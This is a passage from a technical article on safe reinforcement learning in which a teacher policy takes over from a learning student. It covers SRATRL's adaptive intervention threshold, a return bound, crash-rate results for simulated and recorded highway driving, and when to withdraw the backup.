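cost = max(0, 1 − gap / (1.2 seconds × speed))

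At 20 m/s, the cost is zero if the car's gap is at least 24 m and 0.25 if the gap is 18 m. When the cost exceeds a threshold τ, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. SRATRL also uses SaGui's imitation reward and method of weighting the teacher's data.

The threshold changes after every 4,000 steps:

new τ = old τ + 0.5 × (target intervention rate − recent intervention rate)

With a target of 5% and a recent rate of 3%, τ rises by 0.01, so the student gets more freedom. At a recent rate of 15%, τ falls by 0.05 and the teacher takes over sooner.

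Under this rule, a higher threshold reduces interventions, which then raises the threshold again, even if the student is no safer. The intervention rate is therefore an unreliable measure of the student's safety while the threshold is changing. A limit on the threshold τ keeps it from rising indefinitely.

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the return of the teacher and student together can differ from the teacher's own:

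difference ≤ √2 × (1 − ω) × R × √(−log δ) / (1 − γ)²

Here R is the highest reward per step, δ is the lowest probability the student gives any action, and ω measures the teacher's involvement, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete control). With R = 1, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 30,000 × (1 − ω). Returns then lie between 0 and 100, so the limit is informative only if ω is above about 0.997, which leaves the student almost no influence. The limit also does not guarantee safety, as Huang and colleagues state.

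The experimental results are more useful. In simulated traffic of medium density, the policies performed as follows after training, except where noted:

| Policy | Episodes with a crash | Average cost | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 1% | 0.25 | 18.8 m/s |
| Student before training | 75% | 1.96 | 20.3 m/s |
| Student trained with SRATRL | 1% | 0.11 | 21.8 m/s |
| EGPO | 3% | 0.60 | 20.7 m/s |
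| Constrained learning without a teacher | 5% | 0.68 | 20.3 m/s |

The student thus became faster than its teacher while keeping a larger distance from other vehicles. Each training run had 100 test episodes, so the difference between 1% and 3% is two crashes per run. In a test with recorded traffic from a US highway, SRATRL's crash rate was 9% and EGPO's was 11%. The recorded vehicles could not react to the car, which may explain part of the increase in crashes.

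The crash rate also depended heavily on how the student learned from the teacher's interventions. When Huang and colleagues removed parts of the method, the crash rate in medium traffic rose from 1% to 6% with a fixed intervention setting, to 5% without weighting the teacher's data, to 2% without the imitation reward, and to 39% with all three changes.

### When to withdraw the backup

The simplest way to withdraw a backup is on a schedule, but the student may not be ready in time. In SaGui's tests, a version that steadily lowered the guide's probability of acting failed to keep the safety cost within its limit in the two harder tasks, whereas the version that responded to actual costs succeeded in all three. Students also learned more slowly when the weight of the imitation reward declined steadily than when it depended on their safety.

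SRATRL's results also favour withdrawing the backup based on measured safety, although they compare this with a fixed intervention setting, not a schedule. This approach needs small warning costs before a serious failure, such as a cost for a car following too closely, so it does not suit a machine whose first recorded cost is a crash.

A method that withdraws control from the learning policy when uncertainty is high, as CHEQ does, can respond before anything unsafe happens, but low uncertainty does not rule out danger. CHEQ's learning policy drove better than its backup in simulation, but on the real polishing arm it still had little weight at the end of training.

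Oh and colleagues recommend keeping the filter permanently and making it as permissive as possible. The learning policy then never has to be safe by itself, but the machine must always carry the backup and the sensors and computing power the backup needs.
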